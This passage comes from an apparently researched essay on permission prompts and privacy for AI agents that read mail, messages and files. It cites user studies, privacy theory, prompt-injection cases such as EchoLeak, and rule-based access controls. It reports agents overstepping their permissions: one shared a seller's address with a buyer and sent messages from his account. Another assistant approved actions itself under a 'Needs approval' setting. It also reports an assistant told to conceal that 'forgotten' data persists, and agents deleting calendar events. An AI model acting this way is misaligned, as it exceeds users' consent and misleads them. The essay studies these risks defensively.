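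These numbers may not apply directly to real work. The testers had no code of their own to lose. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review commands badly. Even so, these problems don't easily explain why 910 of 1,053 people approved a clearly dangerous command.

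Part of the problem is that coding prompts don't always show what the user is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file incidents involving agents and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't show how often prompts prevented harm.

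### Approving a command is different from opening a message archive

Prompts about private messages are in some ways easier to answer than prompts about code, because most people know what "read your messages" means, while few could interpret a long command. But nobody can undo a disclosure, whereas a developer who approves a bad edit can often find it later and restore the old version.

When an agent only reads data, it also leaves little for the user to check afterwards. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed another 115. Practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could review, such as changed files and logs, and were much less sure how agents used data out of their sight. They were more comfortable granting limited, low-risk access than access to sensitive data. How closely they checked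 a request depended partly on how much they trusted the agent and how rushed they were. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, a warning that applies to models that predict a user's answers.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes the experiment most relevant to a personal assistant. The participants, who worked outside the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked and 7 went beyond it. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action.

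Participants blocked about 60% of the actions that went too far. Only 35% let the assistant read private messages, and the same share let it read recent bank transactions. But 88% let it call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do. Many people would be glad of such a call, so approving it isn't necessarily a mistake. People seem to distinguish between a helpful extra and an intrusion when a prompt describes the action in plain words.

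Yan's participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, but probably because of conditions that would not last in everyday use. They saw only 18 prompts, and more than a third were for something they had not asked for. People would soon stop using an assistant that did this every day, and a better assistant would make unwanted requests less often, which would make them easier to miss. Yan also used invented messages and bank records, so the participants were not risking their own private data.

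### A year of prompts: an illustrative example

No published study has followed ordinary people through months of prompts from an assistant that reads their personal data. A calculation with invented numbers can at least show the scale of the problem.

Suppose an assistant can use eight sources: mail, messages, the calendar, photos, notes, files, browsing history and the screen. It does 40 tasks a day and reads three sources for each, which makes 120 reads a day, or 43,800 a year. Suppose one read in 200 is unwanted, meaning the user would refuse it if she thought about it properly. That makes 219 unwanted reads a year.

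If the system asks every time and she spends 10 seconds on each prompt, she loses 20 minutes a day, or about 122 hours a year. Ten seconds is a reasonable guess, since Yan's participants took about eight. If she catches half of the unwanted reads, about 110 a year still get through, and she answers about 400 prompts and spends more than an hour for each unwanted read she stops.

If the system asks only the first time the assistant reads from each source, the user answers eight prompts, which takes 80 seconds. But if she allows all eight sources, all 219 unwanted reads go through.

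Someone who sees 120 prompts a day would probably catch fewer than half of the unwanted reads. The table keeps the total at 219 unwanted reads and varies the share she catches, using rates from the experiments above. Those experiments involved different tasks, so the rates show a range and don't predict how one person's attention would decline.

| Source of the catch rate | Share caught | Stopped in a year | Let through in a year |
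|---|---|---|---|
| Students at the start, Vance and colleagues | 87% | 191 | 28 |
| Students after three weeks with one design, Vance and colleagues | 55% | 120 | 99 |
| Assumption in the example | 50% | about 110 | about 110 |
| Testers early in a session, Anthropic | 17% | 37 | 182 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts, Anthropic | 5% | 11 | 208 |
| All eight sources allowed once | 0% | 0 | 219 |

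At 120 prompts a day, the user passes 50 before the first day is half over. If her catch rate fell to 5%, asking every time would stop only 11 more reads a year than asking once. She would answer 4,000 prompts for each extra read stopped, which would take about 11 hours at 10 seconds a prompt. In practice she would soon click much faster, which would save time but make her even less likely to notice anything.

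She would also refuse some reads by mistake. In Yan's study, people who were asked to approve every action refused about 6% of the necessary ones. At that rate, she would block seven useful reads a day, and the assistant would fail at tasks she wanted done. She would then have a good reason to approve everything, even if she cared about her privacy.

If she is prompted only once for each source, she has eight broad choices to make. If the assistant uses the eight sources equally, refusing one stops about 27 unwanted reads a year but interferes with 15 of the 40 tasks each day, so most people would probably allow access. If nearly all the unwanted reads involve her messages, refusing that one source is far more effective than inspecting every request. It would then be worth spending several minutes on the first prompt for messages, and the vendor would have good reason to make that prompt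 informative, as Apple is trying to do by showing how many messages the user would expose.

Monthly reminders like Sequoia's would add 96 prompts a year for the eight sources and take 16 minutes of her time. They could help her notice a permission she no longer wants the assistant to have, but would stop none of the 219 reads if she renewed all eight permissions every time.

The result depends heavily on the rate of one unwanted read in 200, which is a guess because nobody has published a measured rate for real assistants. At one in 20, there would be 2,190 unwanted reads a year, and she would probably do better to stop using the assistant than to supervise it. At one in 20,000, there would be about two a year, and hardly anyone would spend 20 minutes a day looking for them.

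## What a permission does not control once it is given

Even a user who answers every permission prompt correctly controls only part of what happens to her data. The prompt determines whether an app can read the data. After that, the operating system usually has no record of what the app does with it and no way to limit that use. An AI agent can use an email it has read for any task that comes up, and some of those tasks will send the email's contents elsewhere.

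### Purpose and destination

If a user lets an agent read her mail to find a hotel booking, the agent can also open every other email, summarise them all and send the summary to the company that makes the agent. macOS allows this and doesn't prompt her when the data leaves her Mac. A Mac app needs her consent to contact other devices on her home network, but not to contact a server on the internet.

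Many agents have to send data off the user's device. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports that each user's Muse runs on its own virtual computer in Meta's cloud, so any email it uses for a task presumably ends up there. Meta says it doesn't share this data with its advertising system or with other people's agents. But it instructs Muse to strip names and other identifying details from what it learns and pass on the lessons, such as when its reminders are most persuasive. Meta confirmed it uses these lessons to improve the product. Users won't learn about this from the settings page where they turn on Full Disk Access.

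The word "agent" may add to the confusion. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, warns in *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* that the word can suggest software with a duty to act in the user's interest, which is far from the case today.

Data can also go to the wrong person. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, Muse had agreed a sale and given the buyer Robb's home address. The buyer turned up late at night, and Muse sent him a message from Robb's account saying "Yep, I'm here!" Robb knew none of this. Muse already had his address and the use of his account, so no permission prompt stopped it from sharing the address or sending the message.

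### What a prompt would have to say

Sellers often give buyers their address, yet Robb's case seems like a breach of privacy. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and the book *Privacy in Context* (2010), offers an explanation. Under this theory, privacy means that information flows in ways that fit the setting it came from. A patient who tells her doctor about her depression expects him to tell a specialist. If he tells her employer, he violates her privacy, even though she told him willingly.

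Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the terms on which it passes, such as confidentiality or a legal duty to report. Changing any of these five can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. In Robb's case, the information and the recipient were normal for a local sale, but the terms were not, because a seller normally agrees to a pickup before a buyer gets the address.

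The table applies her five elements to the hotel booking. It compares what the user has in mind with what the user would see in the most informative prompt so far, the Private Folders prompt in the third test version of macOS 27.3.

| Element | What the user has in mind | What the prompt shows |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it is about | Herself | Nothing |
| Sender | Her Mac | The folder the app wants to read |
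| Recipient | The agent | The app, but not its maker's servers |
| Type of information | One booking confirmation | The number of emails and the date of the oldest |
| Terms | Use it for this trip only | The app can read, change, delete and export everything, including future emails |

To satisfy Nissenbaum's account, the prompt would have to say, for example, that the agent will read the hotel's confirmation, send it to its developer's servers to answer this one question, share it with nobody else and then delete it. macOS can identify the app and the folder, but most of the other details depend on the developer and on what the language model does during the task. macOS also couldn't check whether the app had followed these terms.

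Nissenbaum herself doubts that fuller notices would solve the problem. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), she described a "transparency paradox" in which a notice detailed enough to be accurate is too long for people to read, and a short one leaves out the details that matter. An assistant that makes 120 reads a day would make this much worse. Her account therefore seems more useful for judging what an agent did than for designing dialogs.

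### Inferences that no prompt described

Each permission prompt covers one source of data, but an assistant can combine what it reads from several. A user might let an assistant read her calendar, location and messages, with a sensible reason for each. Her calendar has an entry marked "appt" every other Thursday. On those days, her location is a building that contains a fertility clinic. In a message to her sister, she mentions that she hasn't told work yet. An assistant with access to all three can conclude that she is having fertility treatment and hiding it from her employer, even though she never saw a prompt about her medical history.

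Such inferences don't need a language model or even the text of a message. For *Evaluating the Privacy Properties of Telephone Metadata* (2016), Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell collected phone records from more than 800 volunteers. The records contained numbers, times and durations but nothing anyone had said. The researchers looked up which businesses the numbers belonged to and found that one volunteer had been in contact with a cardiology practice, a laboratory, a pharmacy and a hotline for a heart monitor. They inferred that the volunteer had an irregular heartbeat and later corroborated this from public information. That took some investigation, whereas a language model can do the same for every user overnight at little cost.

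Muse routinely makes inferences of this sort. TIME found that every hour it updates its notes on the user and on people who appear in the chats, messages and emails it has read. Meta designed it to infer goals that users "have not said out loud" and to work out which kinds of reminder get them to act. One example in its instructions is a user who responds better to short nudges after 10 pm.

Combining sources is also the reason people want an assistant. It can't tell someone to leave early for an appointment without access to their calendar, their location and the traffic. A rule against combining sources would remove the risk, but also most of the assistant's usefulness. Meta lets users open the files where Muse keeps its notes and see what it has inferred about them, which a permission prompt couldn't show. But users can see an inference only after Muse has made it, and TIME doubts that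 most of them know about the files.

### Data that doesn't exist yet

As with Recall, someone who lets an agent read her mail in September can't take into account a biopsy result that arrives in March.

An app can also change after it is given a permission. On macOS, the permission normally carries over when the developer updates the app, even if the new version does far more. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's Mac app a plugin that can search a user's old conversations in Messages, draft replies based on them and delete texts, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT отримав доступ до приватних чатів на Mac* (2026). The plugin needs Full Disk Access, along with permission to use contacts and control other apps. Someone who had already given ChatGPT Full Disk Access to search her documents would not have had to grant it again for the plugin, even though she had never considered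 whether ChatGPT should read her messages.

Even if she later withdraws a permission, the app may keep the data it already has. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) collects complaints from early testers of another assistant, Instinct. One tester found that it still brought up their inbox hours after they revoked its access, and that it at first refused to delete stored Gmail. Scattered reports on a blog devoted to AI's failings are weak evidence of how often this happens, but they are plausible, because an assistant with memory has to store that information somewhere.

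Meta says users can tell Muse to forget things. TIME found that doing so doesn't necessarily erase the chat message in which the user first mentioned them, and that Meta instructs Muse not to point this out. A user who asked Muse to forget her diagnosis could reasonably think it had been erased.

### Prompt injection

Someone other than the agent's user or maker can also give it instructions. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants text in a web page, email or document that an agent will read, and the agent follows the text as an instruction. This is possible because a language model receives the user's request and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest.

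Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined OpenClaw and three similar agents and found that all four mix trusted and untrusted text in this way. The paper compares this to a mistake that operating-system designers learned long ago to avoid by keeping each program's memory separate. The agents come with written safety instructions, but only the language model applies them, so later text can override them.

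According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which advises journalists on security, agents are good targets because they read untrusted content, can communicate with the outside world, and often have private data. The programmer Simon Willison has called this combination the "lethal trifecta". An attacker needs all three, since the attack requires untrusted content in which to plant an instruction, private data to steal, and a way to send that data out.

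An attacker needs an agent that can read private data, takes in text from strangers, and can send information out. Permission prompts don't reveal this combination, because each part looks reasonable by itself. Email is an extreme case, because a mailbox is full of private data and any stranger can add text to it. A user who lets an agent read and send her email has therefore supplied all three parts, perhaps with a single click.

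In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could send an employee an email that would later cause Copilot to leak data from the employee's files and messages, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. Copilot already had permission to read everything it would have leaked, so stricter permission checks would not have helped.

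AI companies have made these attacks less likely to succeed. The Freedom of the Press Foundation still considers the problem unsolved, perhaps permanently, and tells journalists not to use agents on any device that holds highly sensitive information. A more practical safeguard for most people is to approve each message before it is sent. OpenAI recommends this for its Messages plugin and, as InternetUA reports, warns that people who give permanent approval for sending lose their last chance to check the text. Approving each message puts the decision at the right point, when data is about to leave, but it still relies on someone reading the text every time.

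### Other software that borrows the access

An attacker may not need to deceive the agent if a malicious program can use the agent's permissions. In September 2026, researchers disclosed flaws in the Mac apps for Muse and ChatGPT that could have let software already on the machine reach whatever those apps could reach. For ChatGPT, that included the user's past conversations and the websites she was signed in to in her browser, according to *Une faille de ChatGPT sur Mac exposait vos conversations et vos sessions* (Loupia, 2026). OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT flaw on 25 September.

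An attacker would first have had to get a program onto the Mac, so these flaws are less alarming than ones that can be exploited remotely. But permission prompts are supposed to limit malicious programs already on the machine, and such a program avoids them by going through an app the user has already approved. An attacker gains more by taking over an agent that can read more data.

Add-ons for agents also give outsiders a more open way in. OpenClaw users can install "skills" written by strangers, which describe how to do a task and may include programs. Pirch and colleagues note that the security service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026. They also count more than 100 publicly catalogued flaws in OpenClaw since its release in November 2025, five of them critical. OpenClaw is unusually open, so these figures would overstate the danger of an agent whose maker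 controls what people can add.

### The people on the other end

When a user lets an agent read her messages, it can also read what other people wrote to her, and those people never see the prompt. Muse's notes cover them whether or not they use Muse. TIME reports that the notes record how the user met them, what they have in common and what they have argued about. Meta responds that Muse remembers information about others that the user chooses to share, but those people might object to the user making that choice.

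Apple acknowledged in its October notice, which Gruber reproduces, that Full Disk Access can also compromise the privacy of people the user corresponds with, but the remedy it announced was to help users decide about "their own data and privacy". A clearer warning may make a considerate user think of her correspondents, but they still have no say in whether she grants access.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in *Privacy Is Power* (2020) that privacy is collective as well as personal. People who send their DNA to a testing company, for example, also reveal something about their parents, siblings and children. On this view the user's consent isn't enough, because the information she gives away isn't only hers. Nissenbaum's account supports a similar conclusion, since the sister wrote in confidence to one person, not to that person's software supplier. The Jerusalem Post's *When your AI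 reads someone else's messages too* makes the simpler objection that nobody asked the other person in the conversation.

CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy* raises the question of whether people can protect an encrypted conversation once the other person has turned on an assistant. They can protect it only a little. Disappearing messages limit how much message history is stored, but they don't stop an agent from reading each message as it arrives. A WhatsApp setting lets someone in a chat stop the others from exporting it or using its messages in WhatsApp's AI features, but WhatsApp can enforce this only inside its own app.

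A permission prompt cannot guarantee the privacy of people who write to the user, because anyone who receives a message can show it to a friend, photograph it or lose the phone it is on. People who write to a Gmail address have also long accepted that Google stores what they write. But a friend who passes on a secret usually passes on only one, knows whose it is and can feel bad about it. An agent can process every conversation its user has ever had, and its maker may be doing the same for millions of other people. Senders could once judge the risk by how far they trusted the recipient. Now they would also have to know which software the recipient had installed and what it was allowed to read.

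### Whittaker's objection to agents with access to everything

Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, argues that agents which need access to messages, calendars and credit cards amount to pervasive surveillance infrastructure (Constantin, 2026, *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'*). She called Copilot's agents a backdoor. At the SXSW conference in March 2025, she gave the example of an agent that finds a concert, buys the tickets and tells the user's friends. It would need the user's browser, card details, calendar and messages, and something close to full control of the system to use them together.

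She is partly concerned about what other developers can promise. Signal depends on the operating system to stop other software from reading a message once it arrives. If people routinely use an agent that reads across every app, Signal can protect their messages only as well as that agent does, however strong Signal's encryption is.

"Backdoor" normally means a hidden way in, and the access is hardly hidden from a user who has clicked through several warnings. The word fits much better for the people who write to her, who don't see those warnings. The objection also applies whoever makes the agent. Sullivan (2026) points out in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* that Apple's own new assistant needs deep access to personal data that the company has walled off for years.

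### How far technical limits can help

Whittaker's argument is strongest against agents that send everything to a company's servers, which not all agents need to do. The Freedom of the Press Foundation notes that Apple Intelligence handles most simple requests on the device and sends harder ones to servers that Apple says it can't look into. Copilot on Windows and Gemini on Android send significant amounts of data to servers that Microsoft and Google can access. Processing data on the device keeps it off company servers, which greatly helps correspondents because their messages stay on a machine they already knew they were writing to. But an agent can still draw inferences from the data or send an address to the wrong buyer.

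OpenAI says its Messages plugin runs entirely on the user's Mac and doesn't keep a full index of their conversations on outside servers, InternetUA reports. But ChatGPT's language models normally run in OpenAI's data centres, so the messages the plugin finds presumably still go there for the model to read. OpenAI's statement rules out storing a copy of the whole archive, which is valuable, but it doesn't rule out sending whatever messages a task requires.

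Limits on network access, such as those in Microsoft's execution containers, can stop an agent from contacting an attacker's server. They can't control what the agent's maker does with data it legitimately receives. They also do little to stop an agent that can send email from leaking data that way, because the stolen data would leave through the same mail server as other email.

Sandboxing can contain both a deceived agent and a flawed one. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, the code that restricts file access runs with the same privileges as the code that handles incoming text, so an attacker who takes control of the text-handling code may be able to disable the restrictions. Operating systems solved this problem decades ago by separating the two kinds of code, and the researchers conclude that similar techniques would address many of the agents' weaknesses. They also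 found that some of what agents do remains insecure by design.

An assistant that reads and replies to strangers' email is hard to secure because the job requires private data, untrusted text and a way to send messages. Its user could split the work between two agents, one that browses the web but can't open her messages, and one that reads her messages but can't send anything without her approval. She would be much safer, but she would have to copy details such as a hotel's address between them herself.

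## Replacing some questions with inference, prediction and written rules

Splitting work between two agents is safer but takes more attention, and most people want an assistant that needs less. Salerno and colleagues cite a review of 59 papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plug-ins, in which Wang and colleagues argued that current products leave users with either approval fatigue or agents that nobody controls. An operating system can ask less often by inferring permission from something the user does anyway, predicting her answer from earlier ones, or applying rules written in advance.

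### A click on a button that the system draws

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) proposed that people should give permission through the ordinary actions of using an app. A photo app, for example, leaves space on its screen for a camera button, which the system draws. When the user clicks the button, the system takes a picture and gives the app that one picture. The paste button in iOS 16 works in much the same way.

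Because clicking the button grants access, most of the design protects that click. The button becomes active only when nothing covers it and it has stayed in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, so an app can't slide it under a finger about to tap something else. The system accepts only clicks and keystrokes from physical devices. An app can draw a convincing fake button, but pressing it grants nothing. An advert inside an app can't show a real button unless the app allows it, because users might think they were giving access to the app rather than to the advert.

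With one-time access, the system, not the app, controls the camera. It takes the picture and immediately gives it to the app, so the app can't save its permission until the camera points at something else. A navigation app can have a button that starts and stops access to the user's location, and a backup app can have a schedule. For files and photos, the system shows a picker that covers several apps and online services, and the app receives only the item the user chooses. Some spoken commands, such as "Take a picture", count as clicks.

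Roesner and colleagues built the design into an experimental operating system. In one evaluation, they reviewed 631 publicly known security flaws in Chrome and Firefox and found 70 that affected users' own data and devices. Their design would have prevented 36 of the 44 in Chrome and 25 of the 26 in Firefox.

In a survey of 139 people, more than 40% wrongly believed that apps could see the clipboard only when the user pasted. In another survey, of 186 people, most thought an app couldn't use the camera or send a text message until they pressed the relevant button, and even more thought it shouldn't be able to. Respondents were less concerned about location. Of the 186, 154 were men, so the survey is only rough evidence of what people in general expect.

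The researchers tried 100 popular Android apps and found that 91 needed private data only in direct response to something the user did. They judged that only five needed permanent access.

Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, objected that tying every access to a click is practically impossible, because apps read data so often and many legitimate reads aren't started by the user. Their disagreement with Roesner and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because Roesner's team counted the access that apps needed for their features, while Wijesekera's team logged all the access that apps made, needed or not.

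The design can't stop an app from tricking people into clicking a button that grants access. Roesner and colleagues give the example of a tic-tac-toe game that uses location buttons as its circles. They argue that such a trick is clearly malicious and exposes the developer to legal action, whereas a developer who merely requests too much access can claim to have been careless. That seems fair, but the threat of legal action only helps if somebody notices the trick.

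### When the click may be the agent's

Under the 2012 rules, an agent's click on the camera button would do nothing, because the click doesn't come from a physical device. An agent that operates other apps would fail at any step that needed such a button. The vendor could make an exception, as macOS does for apps with the Accessibility permission, but then, as with the Open dialog, the click would no longer show what the user wanted.

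A spoken request doesn't always specify what an agent needs to access. "Take a picture" identifies the device and when to use it, but "Book dinner with Ana on a free evening" doesn't mention the calendar, messages or payment card that the task might need. The agent's language model has to work out which of them to use, and it can make mistakes or follow a prompt injection. If the system accepts the model's list as the user's intent, the model is in effect granting its own permissions.

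The picker still works well with agents. An assistant that needed Ana's new address could open the system's picker at Ana's messages, and the user could tap the right one. The user still has to act, but she sees exactly what she is sharing and chooses it herself. This suits a task that needs two or three known items, but it doesn't help when she wants the assistant to search for something she can't find.

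### Predicting the answer from earlier answers

An ask-on-first-use policy is already a crude prediction that a person's first answer will be right for every later request. In 2017, Wijesekera and colleagues measured how often that prediction was correct and tried to improve on it.

In one study, 131 people used a modified version of Android on their phones for an average of 32 days. About once a day, the phone picked a recent read of sensitive data and asked whether the owner would have allowed it. Participants would have refused 60% of the 4,224 reads they judged. For the median participant, asking only the first time an app used a permission, then reusing that answer, would have given the right answer 84% of the time.

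That average combines two groups of people. Ask-on-first-use was right 93% of the time for the roughly half of participants who allowed nearly everything or refused nearly everything, but only 64% of the time for the rest, who decided case by case.

The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that sorts requests into those to allow and those to refuse. It used the type of data, the time of day, whether the requesting app was visible, and how often the user had refused in similar situations, defined partly by which app she was using. It also gave a probability, so the system could prompt her when the classifier was unsure. After learning from other people's answers and from a new user's first 12, it was right 96.8% of the time. Ask on first use also needed about 12 prompts, so the classifier improved accuracy without adding prompts.

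When the classifier had only other people's answers and none from the user herself, its accuracy fell to 67%, and to 56% for people who decided case by case, which is close to guessing. It also did poorly for ten of the 131 participants, with an accuracy of only about 60%. They may have answered at random or for reasons the phone couldn't record.

Wijesekera and colleagues counted wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately. They considered wrong approvals worse, because a user can grant access later but can't take back data an app has already read. In their comparison, an early version of the classifier wrongly allowed access in 4.2% of decisions, compared with 10% under ask-on-first-use prompting.

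These results don't transfer easily to AI agents. More than half of the prompts were about the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can reveal where a phone is, and the answers had no effect on what apps could read. The classifier also relied on which app was asking and whether it was visible, but these clues reveal little when the same assistant works in the background on every task.

### Wu and colleagues' permission assistant

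Wu and colleagues therefore based their predictions on the task. They recruited 205 adults in the United States and dropped two for invalid responses. Participants imagined training a personal assistant and answered 20 questions about sharing data. Each question described a request, the tool that would handle it and the data the tool requested. For each piece of data, participants could choose to always share it, share it this time, refuse this time or never share it. In five of the questions, the assistant also requested data it didn't need.

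People's choices depended heavily on the subject of the task. They chose "always" for 56% of the data in entertainment tasks but only 22% in financial ones. Even within travel tasks, they chose "always" for 44% of calendar requests but only 18% of requests to cloud storage, where the assistant would fetch documents such as passport scans. Older participants chose "always" less often, and heavier users of AI chose it more often.

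Many participants shared too much. When they wrongly thought a piece of data was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time. But the assistant's mistakes made some people more careful. The share of participants who chose "never" at least once rose from 68% to 79% when the assistant requested unnecessary data.

Prediction was possible because each person tended to answer similar questions in the same way, and different people often agreed. About 70% of pairs who answered the same questions had similar preferences for at least 60% of the data types.

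The model combines these patterns using two parts. The first works like a film recommendation system. It finds people whose past choices resemble the user's and bases its suggestions on what they chose in cases she hasn't faced. The second is a language model, which receives her earlier decisions and a description of her that includes her age group, education and attitude to privacy. When the first part's confidence is high, as it was for 35% of requests, its suggestions are added to the language model's instructions as further examples. The language model then predicts whether she would allow the new request and gives a confidence level for that prediction.

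The researchers tested it on 7,563 decisions from 181 participants. The table shows how accurate it was with different numbers of the user's own answers.

| Requests the user had already answered | Correct overall | Allowed data the user would withhold | Refused data the user would share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 4 to 16 | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

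People allowed 69% of the requests in the test, so a system that allowed every request would have been more accurate than the model was when it had no earlier answers to use. That system would also have got every refusal wrong, so the separate error rates matter more than overall accuracy.

The test also left out the hardest cases. Wu and colleagues tested the model only on "always" and "never" decisions, but more than half of people's answers were for one time only. The 85% accuracy therefore applies only to questions that people were willing to settle permanently, and the model's accuracy on the rest is unknown.

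When Wu and colleagues accepted only the most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these predictions covered 25.9% of requests. At that rate, an assistant that makes 120 reads a day could rely on prediction for about 31 of them and would have to ask its user about the other 89, which is still far too many.

If the model made every decision, most of its errors would be refusals of useful reads. Suppose again that one read in 200 is unwanted. At the error rates in the last row of the table, the model would stop about 186 of the 219 unwanted reads in a year, roughly as many as Vance's students would have caught at their most alert. But it would also block nearly 18 useful reads a day. The user would see her assistant fail repeatedly for no clear reason, and would probably switch the predictor off.

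Accuracy also varied from person to person. The model was more than 90% accurate for about a third of participants but averaged 70% for the bottom fifth. For one person, who shared freely on some subjects and refused to share on others, it was right 49% of the time. An operating system that used such a model would have to detect early whose choices the model predicts poorly and go back to asking those people.

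### Whether a predicted yes is consent

Even if the model correctly predicts that a user would let her assistant read her conversation with her sister, she hasn't agreed to it. Similarly, a neighbour who borrows a car without asking because he believes the owner would say yes doesn't have permission, even if he is right. Asking for consent gives a person the chance to refuse, even for a reason that nobody could have predicted.

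A better defence is that the user consented when she turned the predictor on. People often delegate such decisions. For example, an executive may let a secretary decide who sees her diary. Delegating to a predictor seems acceptable if the user knows what it may decide and roughly how often it is wrong, and can check its decisions afterwards. This consent is weaker than agreeing to each disclosure, but so is consent under ask-on-first-use, where one answer can cover thousands of later reads.

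Michael and Roesner found a product that didn't meet this standard. Anthropic's Claude chatbot has a setting called "Needs approval", which implies that the user will decide. In their tests, Claude sometimes approved actions itself under that setting, including the creation of an email draft. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. A user who chooses "Needs approval" has said that she doesn't want her answer inferred, and that applies even here, where the action was harmless and the inference may well have been correct. She could prevent this only by blocking the tool.

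Wu and colleagues don't settle who is responsible when the model wrongly allows access to data. They assume that the model is trustworthy and that users can overrule it, but overruling it is too late if the data has already been shared. The vendor should bear most of the responsibility, because it chooses how confident the model must be to decide without asking the user. A lower threshold means fewer prompts and more wrong disclosures, and the user neither set the threshold nor approved the disclosure.

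It is less clear who is at fault when the model has learned from the user's own carelessness. Wu's participants often shared data that the task didn't need. A model that copies their choices perfectly will also overshare, even though it scores very high on accuracy.

### Rules that the language model can't change

A written rule sets limits before the agent starts work, and software outside the language model checks each action against them. Microsoft's execution containers do this for files and network addresses. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, extended the idea to the contents of apps and web pages. They observed that agents usually get access to all of a calendar or none of it, so an agent that should only add an event can also read and delete others.

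In this system, a permission combines an action, such as reading or creating, with a particular piece of data. The calendar app organises its data by year, month and day, so a user can let an agent read only the entries for 15 October 2026. When the agent attempts an action, the system intercepts it and gets a list from the app of the permissions the action needs. The system then removes the permissions the agent already has from the list, and allows the action only if none remain. If an agent with permission to read the 15th tries to read both the 15th and 16th, the permission for the 16th remains on the list, so the system refuses.

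Such a rule limits the damage an agent can do but can't make it do the right thing. In an example from Sharma and Grossman, a user asks an agent to find room in her calendar, and it makes room by deleting events. A rule that denies the agent permission to change events would prevent this. But a rule may let an agent learn more than the rule's author intended. If an event this week is labeled "weekly", an agent that can read only this week's events still learns something about next week.

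Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 such systems proposed from 2024 to 2026. The proposals differ in how users state a rule, how the system turns it into a precise form, and what enforces it.

In six of the proposals, users write rules in ordinary language. Others offer fixed choices such as "always", "once" and "never", let people fill in structured rules, or label data as private or public. One accepts rules written as computer programs. Five require no rules from the user and infer them from her request and other context, which brings back the problems of prediction.

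Some systems apply the user's choice exactly as she made it or translate it by a fixed procedure. Others use a language model to translate it, which may turn a well-written rule into one she didn't mean.

Twelve of the proposals enforce rules predictably, either with ordinary code or by asking the user. Most of the others rely on a language model to judge each action or to write the code that checks it. That weakens the main advantage of a written rule, because a prompt injection might influence the model.

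None of the 21 combined little effort for the user, precisely defined rules and predictable enforcement. These are hard to combine because people find it easiest to write "don't let it go through my private stuff", while ordinary code needs a list of folders. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a rule later, and none came with a proof that its enforcement code works correctly. Only one protected data from the company that provides the agent. If someone's main worry about Muse is Meta, the other 20 don't address it.

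The five commercial agents in the survey did better at letting users change their minds, with some serious exceptions. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, old sessions kept their access to a folder, and Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke it within the app. They also couldn't set any rules for the browser that ChatGPT's agent mode used on a remote computer. The agent opened Gmail in that browser without asking, although ChatGPT needed permission to open Gmail through its ordinary connection.

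### When people write "ask me"

Even a well-built system depends on people being willing to make rules. Yan tested this with a group of 35 people who supervised the same simulated day as the participants who approved every action. Before the day began, these 35 people set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four actions: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

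Participants who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Their rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11, but these participants blocked 40% of the actions that went beyond their instructions, compared with 60% for people who had to approve each action. The time they saved was too small to measure reliably once Yan included the time spent setting rules.

Most of the unwanted actions went ahead because people approved them when asked. Of the 23 who had chosen "ask" for private information, 17 let the assistant read their private messages. The most cautious people had chosen "never" and so didn't see that prompt, but even with them included, the assistant read the messages of 19 of the 35 people in the rule-writing group (54%), compared with 35% in the group asked to approve every action. People may have felt that setting rules had already dealt with the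 risk, though Yan's experiment can't show this. The comparison was also not fully random, because Yan assigned some later participants only to the rule-writing group.

These results suggest that a system should encourage people to choose "never" when they mean it. A "never" rule needs no upkeep and stays effective however often the system applies it. "Ask" mostly postpones the decision to a moment when the user wants to get on with her task.

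Using plain categories also requires a way to sort an agent's tools into them. Yan used a language model to do this from the tools' descriptions. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Asking the user about doubtful cases reduced that to 11%, which is still a serious failure rate for a rule meant to have no exceptions.

### Declared permissions for agent skills

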